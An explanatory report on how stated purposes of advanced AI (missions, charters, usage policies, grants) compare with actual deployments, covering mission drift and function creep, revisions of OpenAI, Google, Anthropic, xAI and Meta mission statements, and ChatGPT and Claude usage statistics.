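# Stated purposes and actual uses of advanced AI

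## What is a stated purpose, and when does a deployment diverge from it?

Organisations that build, fund or buy advanced AI usually say publicly what it is for. AI companies, or labs, publish missions about benefiting humanity. Research funders justify grants by the diseases or disasters the work might help with, and government agencies request money to reduce their analysts' workload or protect the public. A stated purpose is any such public account, whether in a mission, charter, policy, grant or budget request. Deployment comes after research and testing, when real users apply a system to real tasks.

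A deployment diverges from a stated purpose when the purpose excludes it, does not cover it, or covers it only after someone reinterprets the words. To identify a divergence, people need to know which statement is at issue, how much it promised, and what record of use exists to compare with it. Without these, nobody can check critics' charges of hypocrisy or organisations' replies that the new use was always part of the mission. Whether a deployment diverges matters because a stated purpose might change what an organisation builds and sells, or might mainly win acceptance for what it would have built and sold anyway.

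### How much a statement promises

Mission slogans commit an organisation to less than any other kind of stated purpose. *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao's theory of how organisations stray from their missions, quotes Citigroup: "We responsibly provide financial services that enable growth and economic progress." It is hard to think of anything a bank lawfully does that this would exclude.

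The legal purpose in a charter can be just as broad, but breaching it may lead to a court case. An American charity must exist for charitable, educational or religious ends and may not distribute its assets to the people who run it. A public benefit corporation is for-profit, but its directors must weigh a declared public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

A usage policy is narrower. It tells customers what they may not do with a lab's models, so it mostly binds the customers, while the lab writes, enforces and can change the rules. A prohibition that reads like an ethical commitment can also reduce the provider's legal duties. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses to reduce their regulatory exposure. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes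 strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a provider that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one need not help, or give documentation to, a customer who does so anyway.

Funding justifications tie a purpose to a sum of money, and usually to a date. They tend to be concrete because they were written for someone who could have refused the money.

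Product claims are the easiest to test because they describe what a particular system does for a particular buyer. They can also help determine an AI system's purpose under European law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and the "promotional or sales materials and statements".

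### Ways of diverging

A deployment diverges most clearly from its stated purpose when someone uses the system in a way the statement excluded, such as a use that a policy forbids. Any remaining dispute is then about what happened.

Uses that a stated purpose doesn't mention are harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether they are allowed by default. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine a university hospital that trains a model to predict psychiatric illness from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteer their data for better diagnosis and treatment, but the hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who call its telephone hotline. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to restrict a model to the purposes for which its makers collected the training data. Usage policies generally do the opposite,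 listing prohibited uses and leaving the rest open. European data protection law falls between the two, allowing an organisation to put personal data to a new use as long as that use is not incompatible with the original one. However, that law doesn't cover anonymous data or, in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's view, most trained models while they are being transferred between organisations. The hospital's sale could therefore be prohibited, allowed or open to legal dispute, depending on which default applies. *AI models*, heise online's interview with Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, mentions a similar use by a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

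A third possibility is that someone rewrites the stated purpose to include the new use. *How to Do It Right* (2022), a paper on biometric border control, cites the European fingerprint database Eurodac as a famous case of data being used beyond its original purpose. Eurodac was meant to compare fingerprints so that states could apply the Dublin convention, which determines which country handles an asylum claim. In 2013 EU legislators changed the rules to let police forces search the database as well. After a change like that, the stated purpose matches the use, so anyone who reads only the current text won't see that the purpose has changed.

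Finally, a system may never be put to its promised use. For example, a funder might pay for a flood-warning tool and get only a paper and a demonstration. Journalists have no contract to obtain and no obvious victim to interview in such cases, so this kind of divergence probably gets less attention than it deserves.

### Drift, decoupling, creep and dual use

Scholars have their own words for what goes on here, and the words are not interchangeable.

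Mission drift occurs when an organisation's activity moves gradually away from its founding purpose. The usual example is microfinance, where lenders that set out to serve the poor start making larger loans and end up with wealthier clients. Grimes and colleagues define drift as a break that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they took it to be. They argue that drift is not always a failure, since an organisation may have to act out of character to survive in a changing environment.

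Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, reply that this theory assumes one clear mission, which few organisations have. When an organisation has several intertwined goals, there is no fixed point from which to measure drift. A nanotechnology start-up that turns towards scientific research may be neglecting its products or investing in them, and observers will disagree about which. The same objection applies to any AI lab that promises both careful research and useful products. They also cite microfinance, where Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel Peace laureate, accused lenders of drifting when many of them became for-profit companies. The criticism receded, without the lenders having to change back, once defenders argued that only outside capital would let them reach enough poor people.

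Decoupling is a lasting separation between formal policy and daily practice. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers who work with generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product roles. One manager said a launch involved so many teams and so much bureaucracy that he trusted his colleagues to have checked that the tool was responsible. If his colleagues trust him in the same way, nobody applies the company's policy.

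Function creep happens when a system spreads to uses beyond the one that someone approved. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and later tracks their attendance or checks whether they are wearing face masks. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. In his summary for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops says creep differs from ordinary innovation because people have not properly acknowledged the change, and so have not debated it as they should have.

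Kornweitz thinks the idea of creep is misleading, because engineers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed and the term makes a routine event sound like an accident. That seems right about the technology, but it hardly refutes Koops's point, because a change that engineers expected can still surprise the people it affects. Kornweitz also describes a case in which the software did not change. The UN World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data company with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the Assad government, which might suspect them of passing data to American agencies. According to the programme, Palantir had no access to that data, but the possibility of a new use had still put people in danger.

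A technology is dual-use if it suits both civilian and military or policing ends. A model that recognises tents in satellite images, another of Kornweitz's examples, can estimate the population of a refugee camp, but it could equally count a militia's tents. Being dual-use is not itself a divergence from the model's stated purpose, but it means that a divergence would take little extra work.

### A worked comparison

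In this invented example, a national research council gives a university team €900,000 in 2021 to build an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. In its application, the team promises to "find fresh landslides in satellite images so that mountain districts can warn residents sooner". The team releases the model for anyone to use. By 2025 a border agency is using a retrained version on images of a hilly stretch of frontier, where freshly disturbed soil often means a new footpath. Comparing the stated purpose with the actual use takes five steps.

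1. Fix the wording and its date. The text that counts is the 2021 application, because that is what the council paid for. The team has since changed its website to "terrain monitoring for public safety", and a comparison with that phrase would turn up no gap at all.

2. Decide what would count as a breach, and do it before looking at the record. The application is silent on borders, so watching one is a use that nobody mentioned. Had the grant agreement barred the surveillance of people, it would be an excluded use. There is also a test that has nothing to do with the frontier: does any mountain district now warn its residents sooner?

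3. Choose the record of use. The team's annual reports list geological surveys and leave it at that. The border agency's contract shows what it bought, though not whether anyone switched it on. A use-case inventory, the public list in which an agency sets out its AI systems and what they do, might omit a sensitive one. Server logs would settle most of the question, if an outsider could get them.

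4. Choose the denominator. Fifteen organisations use the model, of which fourteen are geological surveys, so by number of users landslides account for 93 per cent of the use. But the surveys check 100,000 images a year between them, while the border agency, which looks at the same hills every few hours, checks 900,000. By images, landslides are 10 per cent. By revenue they are zero, because the surveys take the free version and only the agency pays a contractor. Counting the people affected means deciding whether a villager who gets a warning weighs the same as a migrant whom a patrol picks up. With a chatbot the choice is between messages, revenue, contracts and people, and it can swing the result just as far.

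5. Look for other explanations. Perhaps a war broke out across the frontier in 2023 and parliament ordered every agency to help. Perhaps the border agency would have bought a rival classifier anyway, in which case the grant made little difference to anyone crossing the hills. If no district has faster warnings, the reason may be that the districts had no money for sirens.

All this can show that a deployment diverged from its stated purpose without settling who caused the divergence. The council funded landslide research, the team carried it out, and the agency found a model that was already available. Under the European Commission's text of Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the border use were high-risk, the agency or its contractor would be responsible for it, and the university would not. Mühlhoff and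 Ruschemeier would start earlier, with the funders and ethics committees. They complain that these bodies often overlook the later reuse of models, which may happen years afterwards and at a different organisation, and they mention models from publicly funded research that end up serving doubtful commercial purposes. Their proposed rule would have restricted the classifier to landslide work from the day of its release.

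### Vague purposes and honest gaps

The invented application named landslides and residents, so it could fail in a way that a promise to benefit humanity cannot, since almost any product benefits some part of humanity. Under European data protection law, purposes as loose as "improving users' experience" or "future research" are usually not specific enough without more detail. Vagueness is harder to fix in general-purpose AI because it is part of the product. The European Commission's text defines a general-purpose AI system by its "capability to serve a variety of purposes", so a deployment has little to diverge from. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report on how the law copes with systems that change, acknowledges that the intended purpose can be harder to discern for these systems and for agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own.

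A loosely worded mission can cover a wide range of conduct. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, used to say that the company existed to make the world "more open and connected". Reporters later found that it had given phone makers access to vast amounts of its users' personal information. Grimes and colleagues count this as drift, but the arrangement fits the mission read literally, because it did make the world more open and connected.

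An organisation that makes precise promises will break more of them than one that makes vague promises, so a raw count of breaches penalises organisations for being candid. When a purpose is vague, it makes more sense to ask what share of the money or usage goes to the work that the organisation itself presents as its purpose.

Even a clear gap is weak evidence of dishonesty. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where commercial motives cannot explain everything. Police officers, researchers, companies and survivor-support groups in this field broadly share a cause but disagree about what acting responsibly requires. The data are also ambiguous, because features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also occur in advertisements for consensual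 sex work. One profession may see a danger to the people in those advertisements where another sees a technical matter. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common such honest gaps are, and people tend to describe their own motives favorably, but the study does make it hard to infer insincerity from a gap alone.

When a commercial firm's practice diverges from its stated purpose, the explanation can be more ordinary than bad faith. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77 per cent of respondents said that they or their teams struggled with a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like, and 37 per cent cited a lack of incentives. One interviewee explained that promotions depend on shipping products. But people chose those incentives, and managers who leave them unchanged for years after staff complain have a weaker claim to good faith. Proving bad faith still requires evidence of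 what the people in charge already knew or planned when they published the statement. In the case of the landslide grant, that evidence might be a letter from the border agency in the team's files, dated a month before the application.

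## What have AI labs said they are building AI for, and how has the wording changed?

The best-known American AI labs describe their purpose in a sentence or two. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it wants artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity. Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its purpose is humanity's long-term benefit. Elon Musk's xAI said it set out to understand the universe. Meta, which owns Facebook, says it wants to bring everyone a "personal superintelligence".

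Labs' earlier statements of purpose were often more specific than the ones that replaced them. A revision narrows a promise when the lab gives up a commitment that outsiders could have held it to. Cutting words from a statement doesn't narrow the promise if the lab makes the same commitment just as firmly elsewhere.

### OpenAI's tax filings, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and it has to describe its mission every year on a public tax form, which the tax authority can use to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. The programmer Simon Willison compared the answers for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), and Fortune printed them in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The nine forms contain six versions of the mission, so it changed five times, not six as Fortune's headline says.

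| Tax years | Openness | Safety | Money | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "openly share our plans and capabilities" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "humanity as a whole", with benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
| 2018–2019 | Gone | Same | Same | Same |
| 2020 | – | Same | Same | "as a whole" goes |
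| 2021 | – | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same | Same as 2020 |
| 2022–2023 | – | Adds AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same | Same as 2020 |
| 2024 | – | Gone | Gone | "all of humanity"; nothing on distribution |

Openness was the first stated aim that OpenAI dropped. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it did not plan "any role in developing commercial products or equipment" and would make its research freely available, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. TribLive, which ran the same story, quotes OpenAI telling the tax authority that year that regularly sharing research with the public was "central to the mission". OpenAI also said it would release software under open-source licences.

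OpenAI's form for 2018 no longer included the sentence about sharing plans and capabilities. In its Charter of April 2018, a longer statement of principles, OpenAI had written that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, so it narrowed its promise openly. It applied that reasoning early on when it hesitated to release the language model GPT-2 because it was unsure of the effects on society. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), now calls that worry misplaced. He concludes that OpenAI should release systems in stages and learn from their use, which falls well short of sharing its plans again.

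The 2021 revision broadened OpenAI's mission from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying the technology itself. The business had already changed by then. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). A year later it had changed its focus. In a December 2024 account of its history, OpenAI (2024) explained that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built a product.

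OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The phrase about financial return was still in OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024), which Altman signed on 13 November 2024. Six weeks later, in the December account, OpenAI quoted the phrase as its original goal and said it had rephrased the mission in 2019 to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That wording was already in the 2018 Charter. OpenAI therefore had two mission statements for more than six years, one on its website and one for the tax authority, and only the second disclaimed a need for profit. The phrase was arguably not simply false, because the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and capped what investors could earn, but it was an odd description of OpenAI by late 2024, when investors were asking for conventional shares.

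### What the last revision removed

The form for 2024 contains only the shorter sentence. Altman signed the form on 17 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI announced that it had turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The shorter sentence therefore describes the restructured organisation more than the one that existed in 2024.

Most of the criticism concerned the removal of the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the removal and argued in Claims Journal that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI was putting profits above the safety of its products. Every earlier filing had included "safe", but "safely" had appeared only in the forms for 2022 and 2023. Gioino reported incorrectly that "safely" had been in all of them.

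Ebrahim's reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which gives reason to doubt that the company set out to remove safety from its purpose. The return's description of the year's accomplishments still refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". It also lists the creation of a Safety and Security Committee and grants for safety research.

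OpenAI has continued to mention safety elsewhere, as Ebrahim acknowledges. In the December 2024 account, it wrote that the mission requires advancing AI's capability, safety and positive impact at the same time. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) included "building safe and aligned systems" among the joint tasks of the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Five months later, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation would fund industry standards, basic safety research and independent testing of AI models. This work is part of a programme called AI Resilience, which also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on children. The Foundation states its mission in the same words as the tax form, and OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company has the same mission.

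*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, found that safety terms on the company's website spiked fivefold in 2023–2024, and that phrases about risk and committees joined the older technical ones. Word counts don't show whether OpenAI promised more, since a company can mention safety testing often without committing to hold back any product.

Ebrahim's better argument is that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. Before the restructuring, OpenAI promised that the new corporation's charter would require the mission to guide all safety decisions. Directors who follow that rule must now decide how much safety "benefits all of humanity" requires. On safety, the last revision mostly shortened the text, but it also moved the commitment from an annual tax filing to posts and programmes that OpenAI can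 revise when it likes.

The other deletions matter more. OpenAI dropped its promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and has not made an equivalent promise elsewhere. It probably did so because, as it wrote in December 2024, it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors wanted ordinary equity at that scale. It also stopped promising to distribute the benefits "evenly". The closest thing in Altman's 2026 principles is a future "where everyone can have an excellent life", which sets a minimum for everyone but does not limit how much more some people get.

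OpenAI has explained the new wording in its tax filing less than the coverage suggests. Gioino quotes the company as saying that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". But OpenAI wrote this in December 2024, nearly a year before Altman signed the form that dropped "safely", and it was describing a rephrasing that it dates to 2019.

### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

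In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

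Few companies promise, as OpenAI did in this clause, to give up their main business in favour of a rival. But the clause left OpenAI wide discretion because it did not specify who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned or how likely it was to succeed. A critic could nevertheless name a rival, estimate its chances and ask OpenAI why it was still competing.

OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause promising to assist a rival and the cap on investors' returns as structural safeguards against reckless behaviour. The cap has gone, since every shareholder in the restructured company owns ordinary stock. It is less clear whether the clause still applies. On 26 April 2026, Altman published the five principles that now guide OpenAI's work, which are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include a promise to assist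 a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

That goes slightly beyond the evidence. The day after the principles appeared, Willison wrote that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI had neither repeated the promise nor withdrawn it. OpenAI set out its public policy agenda in June 2026 and named the five principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI 2026).

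Altman's alternative is looser. He expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could in theory lead to a longer halt than the Charter's clause would, because it does not depend on a rival being ahead. But Altman does not specify what would trigger such a period, and OpenAI does not promise to stop competing with anyone. If the principles have replaced the Charter in practice, OpenAI's promise is now narrower.

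Altman also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't mention the clause or explain why he left it out. A possible reason comes from his personal blog, which Desmarais quotes. He compares AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and he proposes sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this might well think it dangerous for several labs to pool their efforts behind one leader, although Altman doesn't make that argument himself.

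The Charter also defined AGI, the term central to OpenAI's mission, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition for their contract too, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once AGI arrived. Willison relays a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement defined AGI financially, as systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies gave an independent panel the job of verifying any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they made their payments independent of technological progress.

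### Google's list of exclusions

Google's corporate mission, to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful, is older than its AI business and does not mention AI. DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, used to say that it would solve intelligence and then use that to solve everything else. Since merging with Google's other main AI team in 2023, it has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Neither of DeepMind's statements rules out any product, though critics can cite the word "responsibly" when they object to one.

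Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles in June 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. The principles listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. In February 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced a new text with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new text no longer included a separate list of exclusions.

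| What Google said in 2018 it would not pursue | The February 2025 text |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it | Kept as a general test: the likely benefits should substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people | No equivalent |
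| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight and due diligence, to align with those principles |

Google narrowed its commitments between 2018 and 2025. In 2018 it had one test that weighed benefits against risks, and three outright refusals. In 2025 it kept the test, turned one refusal into a goal for its oversight procedures, and dropped the refusals on weapons and surveillance. Google may still turn down a weapons project because the risks are too great, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance that it will.

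The old refusals left room for some military and surveillance work. A targeting tool could be defended as having some other "principal purpose", and governments disagree about which surveillance norms are accepted. Pichai also said that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and that the list of refusals might evolve.

Hassabis and Manyika explained the new text by citing how widely people now use AI and the global competition to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. This is a much clearer reason for working with armed forces than for dropping the exclusion on surveillance, since the 2018 wording ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms, and respect for human rights was one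 of the values Hassabis and Manyika invoked.

### Anthropic's reasons for building what it fears

Anthropic's founders, most of whom came from OpenAI, consider advanced AI dangerous, so they have had to explain why they build it. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its certificate of incorporation states the public benefit it pursues. Willison (2026) compared the certificates from 2021 to 2024. The 2021 version committed the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version gives the purpose as "the long term benefit of humanity". The newer wording is shorter and puts more emphasis on distant effects, but it is hard to think of a product that one version would permit and the other forbid.

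Anthropic gave its reasons at greater length in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay published in March 2023. It argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human ability, so researchers would need such systems to study those dangers, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It also said that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before releasing anything to the public.

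The founders also had a commercial reason. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in "technical development and commercialization". This belief is in tension with the 2022 delay, because a lab can study powerful models without selling them, but has to sell them early to lead the market.

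OpenAI had reasoned similarly in 2018, writing in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The argument has some force, since a lab with no advanced models would have trouble testing safety methods on them, and its rivals would have little reason to copy its standards. But it includes no stopping point, because the same need for safety research applies to each new model, and sales of each model help pay for the next.

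Anthropic's certificate does not set a stopping point either. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the benefit purpose gives the company's directors "legal latitude" to consider wider effects, for example when they decide whether to deploy a system. This allows them to hold a model back but does not oblige them to.

### From humanity to the individual user

When Musk announced xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that an AI with enough curiosity would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. A chatbot contributes to that goal no more directly than almost any other computing project does.

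xAI had also adopted a legal purpose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, pledged to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That purpose did not mention AI, but it did commit the company to something besides profit. In May 2024 xAI ended its benefit status without announcing it. It went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Among the changes at these labs it is the plainest case of a company abandoning a purpose, and xAI offered no public explanation when it made the change.

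Meta changed direction more openly. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said the company's long-term vision was to build general intelligence, "open source it responsibly" and make it widely available so that everyone could benefit. That July, he argued in a letter that open-source AI, which others can download and modify, was the best path for developers, for Meta and for the world. In another letter in July 2025, he described a new aim of "personal superintelligence" for everyone, meaning an AI that knows its user well and helps with the user's own goals, from creative work to being a better friend. He contrasted this with unnamed rivals that he said wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole.

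In the same letter, Zuckerberg weakened his promise of openness. He still wanted to share the benefits broadly, but he said superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The word "responsibly" had already left him some room in 2024, but developers had heard a plan to release the technology. Meta now planned to decide case by case. OpenAI had taken the same position in 2018, also citing safety.

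OpenAI has moved towards Meta's idea of whom AI is for. Its Charter stated that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. The section on empowerment in Altman's 2026 principles describes people using AI to achieve their goals, be happier and pursue their dreams, which he says requires products. He also says OpenAI is buying huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in universal prosperity.

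This makes the purpose much easier to meet. If the aim is to help people do what they want, any use of a product counts as evidence of success. Altman qualifies this aim by accepting a duty to limit harm, including "corrosive societal effects", and by saying that OpenAI may have to trade some empowerment for resilience, though he leaves OpenAI to decide when.

In November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which presents human empowerment both as the reason to keep building AI and as the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could be at least as demanding as the promise to assist a rival, provided OpenAI says how it will measure capability and at what level it will stop.

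## What do people use the labs' systems for?

People mostly use ChatGPT for ordinary tasks like getting advice, looking things up and getting help with their writing. Scientific research, which labs often give as a reason to build AI, makes up a small part of recorded chatbot use, although the number of messages is a poor measure of its importance.

### ChatGPT's consumer users

In September 2025 OpenAI's economists and David Deming, a labour economist at Harvard, published *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), the first large academic study of ChatGPT's internal data. The study used a random sample of messages from consumer accounts. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. The senders were logged-in adults who, as Sherwood News noted,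 had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

A language model sorted the messages, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, and no researcher read them. OpenAI has published the instructions it gave the model. The model had to label a message as work if it was probably part of someone's job, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. It had no information about the sender's occupation. The researchers compared its labels with human judgements on a public collection of chatbot messages, which makes gross errors unlikely, but many messages are ambiguous even to a person.

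The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Work messages grew 3.4-fold over that year, but other messages grew eightfold. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from shifts within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, rather than from new kinds of users joining.

Three topics accounted for nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations: practical guidance (which includes tutoring and how-to advice), writing, and seeking information. Programming and self-expression each made up a small share. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, and they sent over 18 billion messages a week, according to Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*.

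| Kind of message | Share of messages | Messages a week, out of 18 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Not work | 73% | 13.1 billion |
| Work | 27% | 4.9 billion |
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 5.1 billion |
| Tutoring and teaching (part of practical guidance) | 10.2% | 1.8 billion |
| Writing | 28.1% | 5.1 billion |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | 3.8 billion |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 760 million |
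| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 340 million |

The volumes by topic are approximate because they combine average shares over more than a year with a weekly total of 18 billion messages from the end of that period. By then, writing had fallen to 24 per cent, which would be 4.3 billion messages a week. Technical help, which includes programming, had fallen from nearly 12 per cent to about 5, so the estimate of 760 million programming messages is probably too high.

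Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results were "more wholesome and practical" than he had expected, but not a very good story for people who predict huge productivity gains. That seems fair, though "non-work" doesn't mean trivial. The classifier sorted uses by whether they related to employment, so a student revising for an exam or a patient trying to understand a diagnosis would normally count as non-work.

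OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *From asking to doing*, published in August 2026, reported more than 1 billion users. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses. Multimedia, mostly making and analysing images, was growing fastest and had reached 7.8 per cent of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April.

### Claude and the programmers

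Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Anthropic Economic Index, in which usage looks very different. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 36 per cent of its sample of Claude conversations as coding. Educational tasks had risen from roughly 9 to 12 per cent over eight months, and scientific tasks from roughly 6 to 7. By February 2026, coding was still the top use, at 35 per cent of a sample of one million conversations, according to The Decoder. It was also moving from the chat window to the API, the interface through which other software calls the model.

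For the latest edition, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) classified what Claude produced in each conversation. The most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations. That is about half of February's share for coding, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Anthropic had previously classified tasks rather than outputs. The June figure also covers only Claude's chat app and Cowork, its tool for longer office jobs, so it excludes Claude Code, a separate product that many programmers use.

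Around 35 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Both figures are well below ChatGPT's 73 per cent for non-work use. However, Anthropic counts coursework separately, whereas OpenAI uses only two categories, work and non-work, and counts most coursework as non-work.

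Programming is about 4 per cent of use in OpenAI's data and 35 per cent in Anthropic's, so neither figure describes AI use in general. Programmers may prefer Claude. The ChatGPT study also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the Economic Index has mostly sorted conversations by the job tasks they resemble, which gives less weight to idle questions.

### Counting money or consequences

A recipe and a week's worth of software can each count as a single conversation. None of these studies reports revenue by type of task, but it isn't hard to see how much the results could change. Suppose that a category makes up a share *s* of messages, and that each of its messages earns *k* times as much as any other message. Its share of revenue is then

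*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

Programming makes up 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages. If each programming message brought in 15 times as much revenue as each other message, programming would account for 40 per cent of revenue. At 23 times as much, it would account for half.

A ratio of 15 is plausible. In its June edition, Anthropic compared work conversations by the number of tokens they used, a token being a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, so the app took over 15 times as many tokens as the explanation. Companies that use the API pay by the token, so their bills would differ by a similar ratio. ChatGPT's consumer users pay a flat fee or nothing, so for them the calculation is only an illustration. Still, it suggests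 that a lab's income may be spread across types of work quite differently from its messages.

Neither money nor computing power measures how much a use matters to the person. Anthropic found that conversations generally use more tokens when the task is usually done by a higher-paid occupation, but pharmacists were an exception. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer about whether two drugs are safe together takes little money or computing power to produce, though it may matter a lot to the person asking.

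Benzinga (2026) reported on a study by outside researchers of roughly 250,000 conversations in Claude's chat app and Claude Code. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks. The result depends heavily on the definition of "consequential", but it casts some doubt on the idea that people use AI for chores and make the important decisions themselves.

### Science, health and education

The labs have been specific about the benefits they expect. At an event the day after the ChatGPT study came out, the host from OpenAI spoke of "driving scientific discoveries, improving healthcare and education, and boosting productivity". Anthropic calls increasing the rate of scientific progress "a core part" of its public benefit mission.

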